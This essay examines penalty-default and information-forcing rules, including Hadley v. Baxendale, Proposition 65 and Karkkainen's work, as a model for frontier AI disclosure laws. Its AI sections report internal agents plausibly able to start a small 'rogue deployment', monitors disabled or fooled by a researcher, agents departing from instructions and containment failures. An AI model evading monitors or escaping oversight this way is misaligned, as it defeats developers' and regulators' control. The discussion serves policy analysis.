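# Information-forcing rules in law and economics as a model for AI disclosure duties

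## What an information-forcing rule is, and what AI developers know that regulators do not

An information-forcing rule is designed to make the party who knows more reveal what it knows, usually by leaving that party worse off if it stays silent. The idea began in the contract theory of law and economics, a field that studies legal rules through the incentives they create, and environmental lawyers later applied it to regulation. It is relevant to artificial intelligence because, since 2025, the European Union, California and New York have placed disclosure duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A regulator judging how dangerous such a model is starts at a disadvantage, because the company built it, tested it and often used it before anyone outside had seen it.

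Private information is something that one party knows and the other cannot easily find out. For example, the seller of a used car knows that the gearbox slips on cold mornings, but a buyer cannot discover this on a ten-minute test drive in July.

A default rule is a legal rule that applies unless the parties arrange something else. When someone dies without a will, the law divides the property among relatives, and anyone who dislikes that division can write a will. A mandatory rule is one the parties cannot set aside by agreement. For example, a worker who agrees to less than the minimum wage can still claim the difference.

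Many defaults copy what most people would have chosen anyway, which saves them the trouble of writing it down. Craswell's encyclopedia survey *Contract Law* (1998) distinguishes these from defaults that lawmakers hope people will replace. A penalty default is set against the better-informed party so that this party will reveal what it knows in order to escape the default. Car parks use one when they charge the full-day rate to any driver without a ticket. Only the driver knows when the car came in, and the charge gives the driver a reason to keep the ticket and show it.

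*Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation* (Karkkainen 2006) applies to government regulation the term "penalty default", which Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner coined for contracts. A regulatory penalty default is a burdensome legal requirement that a firm can replace with a lighter one by supplying information. A tax office uses the same approach when it withholds tax at the top rate from a new employee's pay until the employee hands in a form. Karkkainen adds that, ideally, regulators would approve the lighter requirement only if it achieves at least as much for the environment as the burdensome one would.

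An information-forcing rule is any rule designed to make an informed party reveal or produce information. Some are flat commands, such as a rule that a bakery must list nuts on its labels. Another is the US Toxics Release Inventory, which requires industry to disclose releases of certain chemicals. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* describes how lawyers and regulators once took the Inventory as proof that disclosure alone could reduce pollution. Staying silent in the face of a command breaks the law, whereas under a penalty default it is lawful but leaves the silent party worse off.

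### Revealing, finding out and checking

Discussions of disclosure often conflate making a firm reveal what it already knows, making it find out what it does not know, and making its statements checkable. Suppose a developer's coding agents (AI systems that write and run software with little supervision) sometimes delete files without being asked. If the company has counted the deletions, the regulator only has to obtain the count. If it has not, the rule has to make the company install the monitoring needed to count them. In either case, the regulator still needs a way to check the count, such as access to logs or an outside auditor.

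Karkkainen distinguishes between getting a firm to reveal information it already holds and getting it to generate information that nobody holds yet. A regulatory penalty default can do both, and the second use helps most when the firm is best placed to do the work. The two aims can conflict, because a firm that must publish whatever it finds has a reason not to look, a problem known as strategic ignorance. Wagner (2004) argues that when the stakes are high, firms resist producing potentially incriminating information. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) see the same danger in pressure on AI companies to publish details of their internal governance.

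Checking what companies disclose requires separate mechanisms. The final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) put more weight than its draft on a "trust but verify" approach, including policy that generates evidence about how companies use AI internally. The statutes that followed only partly adopt this approach. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that California and New York both require large frontier developers to send regulators confidential quarterly summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Neither state requires the underlying evaluation data or has an independent way to verify the summaries. These laws therefore make companies disclose some information and learn a little about their risks, since a company cannot summarise an assessment it never did. They do very little to check what companies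 report, apart from California's protection for employees who come forward.

### What frontier developers know first or alone

Once a company releases a model, outsiders learn about it through user complaints, researchers' tests and competitors' comparisons, whether or not the company cooperates. Kwon and Casper point out that these sources of information are missing for a model used only inside the company. The gap between what developers and regulators know is therefore widest for internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release.

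The capabilities of unreleased models are the clearest example of what developers know and regulators do not. Anthropic's staff widely used a model called Claude Mythos Preview in the later stages of its development, and the company estimated their average productivity gain at fourfold. According to Charnock and colleagues, outsiders know this because Anthropic published it. Testing the public version of a model does not close the gap, because companies often keep "helpful-only" versions for research that comply with any request, while the public version is trained to refuse harmful ones.

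Evaluation results can also be private because outsiders cannot reproduce the evaluation. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of whether its models could automate research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the model under assessment, Claude Opus 4.6, had saturated most of the relevant tests, scoring too near the top for them to measure much, so Anthropic had based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Outsiders could measure Opus 4.6 in other ways, as METR had, but they could not rerun that survey.

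Regulators find it even harder to see how a company uses its models from day to day. Internal systems may read the company's private code, write experimental code and launch the training of other models. Charnock and colleagues list questions that only the developer can answer: what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, whether agents run without human steering for minutes or for days, how much computing power goes to internal models, and whether anyone has tried to fool the monitoring. OpenAI has said that its research team used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex releases. Anthropic has described a 24-hour window for stress-testing Mythos Preview before wide internal use. A regulator cannot learn from either statement how much of the company's work now depends on these systems, or what would have happened if the stress tests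 had found serious problems.

Researchers also disagree about which models to count. Kwon and Casper count only systems available exclusively inside the developer. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does privileged work, such as AI research or maintaining training infrastructure, even if the public can also use it. The wider definition seems better for disclosure, because a public chatbot that also has write access to its developer's training code presents risks that no customer could observe.

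In the fullest outside look so far, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR could read the raw text in which the models reason before they answer, and it received non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission, but that they lacked the means to make one highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR wrote that the depth of access allowed it to reach a conclusion without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

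Incidents are the last part of the inventory. METR examined some incidents from public documents and others from private reports by the companies. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all announced serious failures to contain AI agents, as the legal research institute LawAI (2026) noted. The public record depends heavily on such announcements. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on AI systems that depart from their instructions, treats the available counts as known undercounts. It cites a dataset from the research group Transluce that moved the earliest known agent activity from May back to March, two months before any incident that a developer had disclosed, and possibly to November 2025.

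Developers don't know some of this either. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking the software that monitors its agents, found several new vulnerabilities, and disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort. METR thinks current models would find it very hard to do the same, because monitors that could see the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. Still, a duty to disclose known weaknesses would presumably not have revealed these, since finding them took a deliberate search.

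### When forcing information works

A rule can make a party disclose useful information if the party knows the fact or can learn it, if staying silent would leave the party worse off than disclosing, if someone can verify the disclosure, and if the recipient can act on it. Each of these conditions is harder to meet with AI.

A duty to report something that nobody can measure produces paperwork and guesses. *AI Regulation*, an essay from Stanford, warns that disclosure rules for AI may demand information that is impossible to collect, and the saturated tests of Opus 4.6 show how a company can end up asking its own staff for their opinion. Lawmakers can also impose the duty on the wrong party. Craswell notes that it may be unclear which side of a contract is better informed, and that this may vary from case to case. The developer plainly knows more about internal deployment, but a hospital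 may know more about what a released model did in its billing system.

The condition about cost takes the form of a simple inequality. Let *p* be the chance that a regulator discovers a concealed fact, *F* the penalty for concealing it, and *C* what the firm loses by speaking, in customers, lawsuits or secrets passed to competitors. A firm that cares only about money speaks when

*p* × *F* > *C*.

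California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to disclose information about their training data, looks weak on this test. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) reports that the civil penalty is up to $2,500 per violation and that full disclosure can increase the risk of litigation. Even if detection were certain, a developer facing a single penalty would save money by staying silent if disclosure added more than $2,500 to its expected legal costs. Penalties can add up over many violations, but a copyright suit is expensive. The EU AI Act, by contrast, allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaches of its transparency provisions.

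For internal systems, the problem is *p*. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators need facts about a company's computing power, models and uses to establish that the law covers it, but often lack authority to demand those facts until they have established it. Near-misses are even harder to learn about, because an event that hurt nobody leaves no victim to report it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, concludes that neither insurers nor voluntary reporting schemes are likely to get developers to share near-misses that could damage their reputation, and that some mandatory disclosure will probably be necessary. Even without a law, developers may disclose voluntarily if outsiders treat silence as bad news, until nearly all of them do. This process, called unravelling, requires outsiders to know that there is something to disclose.

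METR openly acknowledges the limits of its pilot as a form of verification. Each company could leave silently at any point before it approved the release of its non-public information, and each could redact or anonymise information about itself. METR also withheld some unflattering claims that it thought neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it says it designed the pilot partly to maintain good working relations with the companies. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate its risks, but they think the incentive to mislead is weak because regulators can later use published statements against a developer if they prove false. This deterrent depends on false statements eventually being discovered, which may not happen if a model is only used inside the company. Other industries do not rely on later discovery. Kwon and Casper point to nuclear inspectors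 who work on site with real-time monitoring data, and to drug companies that must submit trial protocols before testing begins.

Even true, verified information is useless to a recipient who cannot act on it. Craswell's example from contract law is a mass-market seller who learns how much one buyer stands to lose but cannot practicably adjust the price or product for that buyer. A regulator is in a similar position when a report arrives late or nobody on the staff can interpret it. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day through February. By March the assessment may no longer match the system, and if the company has judged each small change immaterial, it need not report before the next quarterly summary. Continuous oversight would fix the timing, but it would cost companies more and require regulators or auditors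 with enough technical expertise to understand what they were monitoring.

### Explaining a law and justifying it

The economist Maskin, in *On the Rationale for Penalty Default Rules*, distinguishes what the law prescribes, which he calls an empirical matter, from what it should prescribe. Lawyers have not always made this distinction. When the law professor Eric Posner complained that economic analysis had failed to explain contract law, Ayres replied that modern scholars were not trying to predict the content of existing rules, and that that project was decades old.

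The theory of information-forcing explains a law if the law works by leaving firms worse off when they withhold information than when they disclose it, or if its drafters meant it to work that way. Evidence for this can come from the law's text, its drafting history and how firms respond to it. The theory also justifies the law if the information is worth the burden of obtaining it and no less burdensome rule would obtain it.

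In an example from Karkkainen, US federal agencies must write a long environmental impact statement before any action that would "significantly affect" the environment. Agencies learned to avoid this burden by adding measures to their projects that brought the expected harm below "significant". This inadvertently turned an ordinary procedural duty into a regulatory penalty default. The theory explains how the rule came to work this way, but not why Congress passed it. Whether the result is good depends on whether the promised measures protect the environment.

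The drawbacks of requiring AI companies to disclose information are fairly specific. Charnock and colleagues note that details of a company's safeguards could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, to evade them, and that news that one company has shifted computing power to internal research could push its competitors to do the same. They judge most of these risks manageable if companies publish summaries and give the sensitive detail to regulators or auditors in confidence. That view is reasonable, but it depends on regulators who can understand the sensitive detail and keep it secret. A legislator could accept that a disclosure duty has the structure Karkkainen describes and still vote against it, because summaries that nobody checks may not be worth the effort of writing them.

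## Hadley v. Baxendale: a contract rule that makes the better-informed party speak

The standard example of a penalty default comes from an English case about a flour mill. In May 1853 the crank shaft broke on the steam engine that powered the City Flour Mills in Gloucester Docks, and the mill stopped. Its owners, Joseph and Jonah Hadley, had to send the broken shaft to the engine's makers in Greenwich as the pattern for a new one. They hired the carriers Pickford & Co., whose senior partner was Joseph Baxendale (Conway-Jones 2016, *How a Gloucester Flour Mill Made Legal History*).

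According to the report of the Court of Exchequer's *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854), one of the Hadleys' servants told the clerk at Pickford's office on 13 May that the mill had stopped and that the shaft had to be sent immediately. The clerk answered that anything sent by noon would reach Greenwich the next day. The Hadleys handed over the shaft before noon on the 14th and paid £2 4s. Pickford's delivered it late through "some neglect", and the mill stood idle several days longer than it should have.

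The Hadleys sued for the profits they had lost in those days. The carriers replied that this loss was too remote from their mistake. The trial judge left the question to the jury, which awarded the Hadleys £25 on top of what the carriers had already paid into court. In February 1854 the Court of Exchequer ordered a new trial and said the next jury should leave the lost profits out of the damages.

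### The foreseeability rule

Baron Alderson, giving the court's judgment, held that someone who breaks a contract owes damages for losses that arise from the breach "according to the usual course of things". They owe damages for unusual losses only if both parties could reasonably have had those losses in mind when they made the contract. A miller who wants cover for an unusual loss therefore has to tell the carrier about it beforehand.

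Alderson thought that a late shaft would not usually stop a mill. He reasoned that the Hadleys might have had a spare, or that another part of the machinery might also have been broken, and in either case the delay would have cost them nothing. According to the teaching notes that Chicago-Kent's law school publishes with the Court of Exchequer's judgment, these examples show only what is possible, and Alderson offered no facts to show that most millers had a spare shaft.

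The case is awkward as a lesson about speaking up because the Hadleys apparently did speak up. According to the account of the trial, their servant told the clerk that the mill had stopped. Alderson nevertheless wrote that the carriers knew only that the article was the broken shaft of a mill and that the plaintiffs were its millers, and he did not reconcile the two accounts. Telling the clerk may not have been enough. Adler (1999), in *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale*, says that a party avoids the rule by communicating the unusual risk and also getting the other side to agree to cover it. Telling the clerk about the stoppage and paying the ordinary price would not secure that agreement.

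The rule's boundary is also unclear. The Chicago-Kent notes discuss an 1890 case in which a telegraph company mistakenly transmitted a coffee dealer's order for 1,000 bags as 2,000, and the price of coffee then fell. The court held that the company could reasonably have foreseen the loss on the extra 1,000 bags. It is not obvious why a telegraph company should foresee a fall in the coffee market if a carrier need not foresee that a mill will stop without its crank shaft. Shippers who cannot tell in advance which losses count as usual do not know how much they could lose by staying silent.

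Alderson gave one reason that economists later built on. If the carriers had known the special circumstances, he wrote, "the parties might have specially provided for the breach", and it would be unjust to deprive them of that advantage. He plainly expected that parties who knew about an unusual risk could bargain over it, but his concern was fairness, and he said nothing about encouraging millers to disclose such risks.

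### Ayres and Gertner, and Bebchuk and Shavell

The limit on damages is a default, so a shipper can avoid it by describing the unusual loss it could face and agreeing on terms to cover it. By the early 1980s, several law-and-economics scholars had suggested that this gives shippers with unusual losses a reason to identify themselves. Ayres and Gertner developed this idea into a general theory in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989).

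As Adler sets out the argument, a carrier cannot tell that one of two similar-looking crates holds a shaft for a mill that has no spare. If the law makes carriers pay every loss in full, the mill owner has good reason to keep quiet, because it pays the same price as everybody else and recovers its whole loss if the crate is late. The carrier therefore handles both crates in the same way. Limiting liability to ordinary losses removes the incentive to keep quiet. The mill owner now bears most of the loss unless it tells the carrier what is at stake, and once it does, the carrier can take more care with the crate and charge for that care.

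Ayres and Gertner applied the idea well beyond late deliveries. Through some of their penalty defaults, people learn what the law is. For example, an estate agent knows how the law fills gaps in a contract with a house seller, and the seller probably doesn't. If the default favours the seller, an agent who wants different terms has to write them into the contract, where the seller can read them.

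In 1991, Lucian Bebchuk and Steven Shavell published a formal model of *Hadley* in *Information and the Scope of Liability for Breach of Contract*. They worked out how buyers and sellers would behave under limited and full liability and compared that behaviour with what would be best for everyone together. They did not conclude that limited liability is always better, and Adler reports two of their qualifications. Limited liability falls short of the ideal if buyers with high losses never disclose them, and it can fall short even when they do, because people may spend too much on contracting.

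### A worked example

Suppose that 100 shippers each send one crate. A delay costs 90 of them 10 each. The other ten own mills that will stop, and a delay costs them 100 each. With ordinary care, a carrier delivers late one time in five. Extra care costs 5 per crate and cuts the chance of delay from 0.2 to 0.1. Describing an unusual loss and agreeing terms to cover it costs a shipper 2. Carriers compete, so their prices cover their expected costs and no more. (The prices here leave out the basic cost of carriage, which is the same for everybody.)

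Extra care costs 5. It reduces a mill owner's expected loss by 0.1 × 100 = 10, but an ordinary shipper's by only 0.1 × 10 = 1, so it is worth buying only for mill owners. The carrier cannot limit extra care to mill owners until it knows which crates are theirs.

Under a rule like *Hadley*'s, the carrier owes a silent shipper at most the ordinary loss of 10. It charges 0.2 × 10 = 2 for taking on that risk. A mill owner who says nothing pays the 2 and bears the other 90 of any loss itself, so its expected cost is

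2 + 0.2 × 90 = 20.

A mill owner who speaks pays 2 for speaking, 5 for extra care and 0.1 × 100 = 10 for full cover:

2 + 5 + 10 = 17.

All ten mill owners therefore speak.

Under full liability, the carrier owes each shipper whatever that shipper loses. If every shipper stays silent, the carrier charges each of them 0.2 × 19 = 3.8, based on the average loss of 19 from a delay. A mill owner stays silent because it already has full cover for 3.8 and would pay 17 if it spoke up. An ordinary shipper's own risk costs the carrier only 2, but agreeing a lower limit would cost the shipper another 2. Its total would be 4, more than the 3.8 it pays now, so it stays silent too. The carrier takes no extra care with any crate, because that would cost it 5 per crate and save it only 1.9.

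| | Liability limited to 10 | Full liability |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to each ordinary shipper | 2 | 3.8 |
| Cost to each mill owner | 17 | 3.8 |
| Total for all 100 shippers | 350 | 380 |

Under full liability, the carrier charges one price to shippers it cannot tell apart, which economists call pooling. When liability is limited, the mill owners identify themselves and get different terms, an outcome known as separation.

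The total falls by 30 because each of the ten mill owners spends 2 on speaking to get extra care that saves 5 more than it costs. The mill owners would still prefer full liability, under which each pays 13.2 less because the ordinary shippers subsidise their cover.

The advantage of limited liability depends on what it costs to speak. The next table gives the total for all 100 shippers at four costs.

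| Cost of speaking | Liability limited to 10 | Full liability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 330 | 330 |
| 1 | 340 | 420 |
| 2 | 350 | 380 |
| 6 | 380 | 380 |

If speaking is free, shippers reveal which kind they are under either rule, so the default makes no difference. If speaking costs 1, full liability does worst, because the 90 ordinary shippers find it worthwhile to speak. Together they spend 90 to agree on lower limits, while the extra care this brings the mill owners saves only 50. If speaking costs 6, even the mill owners stay silent, and the choice of rule affects only who pays.

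The mix of shippers also matters. If 90 of the 100 were mill owners and ten were ordinary shippers, limited liability would make the 90 mill owners spend 2 each to report a situation that most shippers shared. Under full liability, only the ten ordinary shippers would speak up, and the total would be 1,390 instead of 1,550.

Geis (2005), in *Empirically Assessing Hadley v. Baxendale*, used marketing research on what people would pay for three everyday products (a pen, a slice of cake and a can of Coca-Cola) to estimate how buyers' valuations are distributed in real markets. He then compared limited and full liability by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Limited liability did better in all three markets.

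This is limited support for the theory, because a late piece of cake rarely shuts down a business and Geis had to assume many of the other inputs. He also lists conditions that would reverse the result. Full liability does better if speaking costs high-value buyers much more than low-value ones, if most of the benefit from better-informed care goes to low-value buyers, or if high-value buyers are much more likely to suffer an unusual loss. The last condition is close to the problem Adler had raised six years earlier.

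### Why a mill owner might still stay silent

In the example, as in the standard models, every shipper knows exactly what a delay will cost. Adler argued that this assumption leaves out a reason for shippers to stay silent. In reality, a delay may do a lot of harm or none. A high-loss shipper is then one who is more likely to suffer a loss of any given size, including an ordinary one.

Suppose we change the example so that ordinary shippers usually have a spare shaft. Four delays out of five do them no harm, and the fifth costs them 50, so their average loss from a delay is still 10. Suppose also that the court sets the limit on damages at 50, because that is what an ordinary shipper loses when a delay does cause harm. Mill owners still lose 100 every time.

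An ordinary shipper who stays silent now costs the carrier 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average, while a silent mill owner costs it 0.2 × 50 = 10. The carrier cannot tell them apart, so it charges everyone the average, which is 2.8. A mill owner who stays silent has an expected cost of

2.8 + 0.2 × 50 = 12.8.

Speaking would still cost the mill owners 17, or 15 if the conversation were free, so they keep quiet. Nobody gets extra care, and the total returns to 380.

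Mill owners keep quiet because ordinary shippers subsidise each of them by 7.2. A mill owner who speaks gives up that subsidy, because the carrier learns that the mill is more likely to make a claim and that its claim would be larger. The carrier isn't exploiting mill owners by charging them more, since the higher price is what it costs to serve them.

Adler argues that to know whether a penalty default will work, lawmakers would have to know the size of the subsidy, which depends on the whole range of losses in each group. He calls this potentially "a heroic task". If shippers are going to stay silent anyway, full liability may even be the better rule, because the carrier then chooses its level of care based on the full average loss. Some high-loss shippers may also speak while identical ones do not. As high-loss shippers leave the pool, its price falls towards the ordinary price, so the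 subsidy grows for each of those who remain.

He also considers fixing the problem by paying every victim of a delay a fixed sum equal to the average ordinary loss. If that sum were 10, silence would again cost a mill owner 20, and all ten would speak. But an ordinary shipper would collect 10 for every delay, whether it lost nothing or 50. That would encourage people to invent delays, and it would leave cautious shippers exposed to the large loss they most wanted covered.

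An older objection does depend on the carrier having market power. Jason Scott Johnston argued in 1990 that the standard account neglected bargaining strategy. A mill owner who admits that an idle week would be ruinous also reveals how much they might be willing to pay. In the original example, speaking saves the mill owner 3. If a carrier with no rivals raises its price by more than 3 in response, the mill owner would have done better to say nothing. Competition between carriers prevents this, though I assumed it in the example only to keep the prices simple.

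Both pairs of authors replied to Adler in the same issue of the *Stanford Law Review*. They accepted that shippers can pool under a penalty default, but stressed that pooling is not inevitable and may not be common. In *Hadley reprise*, Adler agreed "emphatically" that penalty defaults may efficiently separate the parties in some circumstances, and perhaps in a broad range of them. He had claimed only that the range is narrower than earlier scholars understood. He said he had cut a line from a draft suggesting that this uncertainty favoured the traditional approach to defaults, calling it "glib". The two sides still disagreed mainly about how often separation happens, which nobody can settle with a model alone.

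### Does contract law contain penalty defaults, and should it?

Eric Posner doubted that anyone could settle it with data either. As Geis recounts, Posner argued in 2003 that lawmakers could probably never measure how much buyers value performance and, even if they could, would not know how to add up all the other variables. Ayres (2003), in *Valuing Modern Contract Scholarship*, conceded much of this. He and Gertner had found six legal regimes, each best for some values of contracting costs, and had written that the choice among them can depend on facts "that lawmakers are unlikely to know".

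Ayres still thought the work was valuable, because a single counterexample is enough to correct lawyers who wrongly believe that a default should always copy what most people want. He also thought that lawmakers can often tell which problem matters most for a particular kind of contract, even if they cannot measure everything. This sensible defence supports looking for penalty defaults in settings where someone knows the facts, but it gives no general reason to expect them to work.

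The argument resumed in a symposium published in 2006 in the *Florida State University Law Review* (volume 33, number 3). Posner (2006) argued the claim in his title, *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law*. Maskin asked whether penalty defaults have a theoretical rationale. Ayres answered both in "Ya-Huh: There Are and Should Be Penalty Defaults". He read Posner as denying that such rules exist and, more tentatively, wrote that Maskin "seems to claim" that they are not efficient.

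*Hadley* itself is poor evidence on whether penalty defaults exist. In the worked example, 90 of 100 shippers prefer limited liability because it costs them 2 instead of 3.8, so a court that only wanted to follow the majority's wishes would choose the same rule as a court that wanted to make mill owners speak. A default that hardly anyone would want is a better test. Ayres and Gertner's example was American courts' refusal to enforce a sales contract that omits the quantity, which gives both sides a reason to write it down. Someone who agreed with Posner could reply that a document without a quantity is not yet a contract, so there is no default. The dispute is then partly about labels, but the incentive to write down the quantity exists either way.

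The example gives a conditional answer to Maskin's question. Limited liability has a rationale there because it reduces total costs, but that rationale disappears if speaking is free or costs more than 5, and it can disappear when losses are uncertain. A lawmaker who is confident about the type of rule still has to choose the limit. Oren Bar-Gill's contribution to the Florida State University Law Review symposium calculated the best cap on damages for a market with competing sellers and many kinds of buyer. He found that when communication costs are low, the cap should be well above the average buyer's loss, because a cap set at the average would make too many buyers speak.

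### What is missing between a state and an AI developer

*Hadley* can apply directly to AI when a developer sells its model to a business, but in that case it pushes the customer to disclose. A hospital that would lose an unusual amount if a model failed in its billing system has to tell the developer before they make the contract if it wants to recover that loss. Disclosure laws for frontier developers, by contrast, are meant to make the seller give information to the state, which is not a party to the sale.

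The Hadleys and Pickford's both stood to gain from a deal in which the carrier knew about the mill, but a developer disclosing its model's dangers to a regulator has no such bargain to make. A miller who speaks gets better care for its shaft, whereas a developer that tells a regulator its model can help people break into computer networks gets no comparable service in return. Most of the people whom the model might harm also have no contract with the developer. In his introduction, Adler extends the theory to parties who are dangerous to others, and remarks that "one likely to injure others would not freely confess this trait". A frontier developer with bad test results is much closer to that position than to the Hadleys'.

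A developer also usually cannot find out in advance what a regulator will do if it reports a worrying result. The regulator may ask a few questions, or it may require months of extra tests and delay the release. A mill owner can compare 17 with 20 before saying anything, and can try another carrier if one asks for 25. The developer cannot take the same model to a competing regulator for the same market. In this respect a regulator resembles Johnston's carrier with market power, which can use what it hears to demand more. A regulator may have excellent reasons for demanding more, but the developer's incentive to stay silent is the same.

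Finally, a developer generally has no right to opt out. The shippers in the example can choose between silence with a low limit and speech with full cover, but a flat duty to report has to rely on detection and penalties. Contract theory does offer some support for mandatory rules. Ayres notes that scholars agreed early on that lawmakers could justify them only by the need to protect someone inside or outside the contract. The possible victims of a dangerous model are mostly outside it, which is a good argument for regulating the developer. But this argument differs from the one about the mill, and it does not show that the developer will tell the truth.

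A regulatory penalty default can supply some of what is missing, because it gives firms a choice and, if the legislature states the terms in advance, a rough idea of the consequences. California came close to this in 1986 with Proposition 65, which required warnings and so gave industry a reason to want safety thresholds.

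## Proposition 65: a warning duty that gave industry a reason to want safety thresholds

In November 1986, nearly two-thirds of California's voters approved Proposition 65, a ballot initiative on toxic chemicals. It is best known for labels warning that a product contains something "known to the State of California to cause cancer". *The Hidden Success of a Conspicuous Law* (Polsky and Schwarzman, 2020) explains that the law's drafters mainly wanted companies to design safer products so that they would have nothing to warn about.

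### From a listing to a safe harbour

California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) keeps a list of more than 900 chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm. Once a chemical has been on the list for a year, any business with at least ten employees must give a "clear and reasonable warning" before knowingly exposing anyone to it.

A business does not have to warn if it can show that the exposure is below a risk threshold. For a carcinogen, the threshold is the dose that would cause one extra case of cancer among 100,000 people exposed for a lifetime. For a chemical that harms reproduction, it is one-thousandth of the dose that has no observable effect.

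Suppose a pottery finds lead in its glaze. It has to work out how much lead reaches someone who eats from its plates every day, and then how much lead a person can take in without crossing the threshold. An opponent can dispute both calculations in court. OEHHA can settle the second by publishing a safe harbour level. If lead exposure from the plates stays below that level, the pottery owes no warning.

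Courts can impose penalties of up to $2,500 a day for each violation. Polsky (2017) notes in *Proposition 65*, her testimony to a state Assembly committee, that each sale of a product might count as a separate violation. A shop that sold 1,000 unlabelled mugs could in theory owe $2.5 million. If no public prosecutor takes up a case, anyone can bring it in the public interest after giving 60 days' notice. A private plaintiff who wins keeps a quarter of the penalty and can recover legal fees.

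Under conventional regulation, an agency has to produce the evidence for a limit, so a company has a reason not to collect data that might justify one. Proposition 65 puts the burden of proof on the business. In a 2001 case that Karkkainen describes, plaintiffs sued dentists for failing to warn patients about the mercury in their fillings but offered no evidence that the fillings did any harm. A California appeals court held that the dentists had to prove that the risk was insignificant.

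Factories face even more uncertainty. A plant that emits a listed chemical has to work out which streets the fumes reach and how to warn the residents, and a jury may later decide that a newspaper advertisement was not enough warning. David Roe, the environmental lawyer who drafted the initiative, said that "scientific uncertainty results in legal uncertainty for private industry." A published safe harbour level removes much of that uncertainty, so companies have a reason to give OEHHA the data it needs to set one.

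### Karkkainen's regulatory penalty defaults

Proposition 65 is Karkkainen's main example of a regulatory penalty default. It burdens companies with a vague duty to warn, but by supplying information they can obtain a numerical threshold that is less burdensome to meet.

The parties to a contract can replace a default rule by agreeing between themselves. Environmental law starts from mandatory rules, because polluters would otherwise leave other people to bear the costs, so a company can escape a regulatory default only on terms that the government accepts. A bad bargain between a polluter and a regulator hurts the people downwind, whereas a miller and a carrier who strike one mostly hurt themselves.

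A regulatory penalty default can make companies act as well as gather information, because a company that has helped set a threshold still has to get below it. Karkkainen also points out that the penalty can be uncertainty. A polluter may dread Proposition 65 without knowing what a violation would cost.

Another of Karkkainen's five examples is the Endangered Species Act, which prohibits landowners from harming listed animals, even by damaging their habitat. Since 1982, landowners have been able to get a permit by submitting a conservation plan that satisfies the US Fish and Wildlife Service. Few applied at first, because the plans were expensive, approval was discretionary and the agency enforced the ban inconsistently. In the 1990s, the federal government used the listing of a songbird, the California gnatcatcher, to pressure developers across southern California. By September 2001, landowners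 and officials nationwide had negotiated more than 360 plans covering 30 million acres. Some Californian landowners thought the process looked like extortion, and Karkkainen concedes that the two are hard to distinguish.

Two other laws put pressure on governments. In 1984, Congress set deadlines after which certain hazardous wastes would be banned from landfills unless they met treatment standards that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had yet to write. After a decade of inaction, the EPA met every deadline, and the waste industry had good reason to help. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA must impose a federal plan on any state that fails to produce an adequate one for meeting national air standards. Most states write their own. Critics doubt that the EPA could take over if many states refused. The EPA also judges the plans mainly on the states' own data, which allows states to submit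 optimistic forecasts.

His last example is the environmental impact statement, which federal agencies avoid by promising to reduce a project's harm. Agencies make about 50,000 findings of "no significant impact" a year, and he thinks a large fraction probably rest on such promises. Courts disagree about whether the promises bind the agencies, and the agencies seldom check whether the measures worked.

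### What Proposition 65 achieved, and at what cost

California set nearly 300 numerical standards under the law without a single legal challenge. Karkkainen quotes a 1990s review panel that called this "100 years of progress", by federal standards, in identifying hazards and assessing risk and exposure. Because that phrase is praise rather than a measurement, the lack of lawsuits is better evidence that industry wanted the standards.

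The early pace does not seem to have lasted. In 2012, OEHHA said it expected to set levels for over seventy more chemicals within two years. Yet Polsky and Schwarzman put the total at "more than 300" in 2020, close to Karkkainen's figure from 2006. These are round numbers, but they suggest that about two-thirds of the listed chemicals still had no safe harbour level. Companies may have pushed hardest for levels for the chemicals they used most, then lost interest.

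Karkkainen also cites Roe's figures for air pollution. Between 1988 and 1997, emissions of carcinogens fell by 85% in California and by 50% nationally. Other regulations and changing attitudes to pollution may explain some of the difference.

The effect on products is easier to see. According to Polsky, manufacturers have reformulated thousands of products to avoid having to warn the public. For example, they took lead out of ceramic plates, crystal glasses and the foil on wine bottles. Companies tend to make such changes in all their products, including those sold outside California, according to Silent Spring Institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law*, which summarises a 2025 paper by Ohayon, Polsky and Schwarzman.

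Nationwide reformulation makes the law's effect on health hard to measure, because the rest of the country is no longer an unaffected comparison group. *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States*, by Knox, Schwarzman and colleagues, uses a national survey that measures chemicals in people's bodies. Silent Spring Institute's *People's exposure to toxic chemicals declined in the U.S* reports that exposures fell after California listed the chemicals. Nationwide reformulation could explain a national fall, but so could federal rules or changes in fashion. The institute discloses that some of the project's funding came from payments that litigants made in place of Proposition 65 penalties.

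Much of this evidence comes from people who support the law. Polsky used to enforce it for the state attorney general, and she and Schwarzman call their article "inherently and intentionally lopsided".

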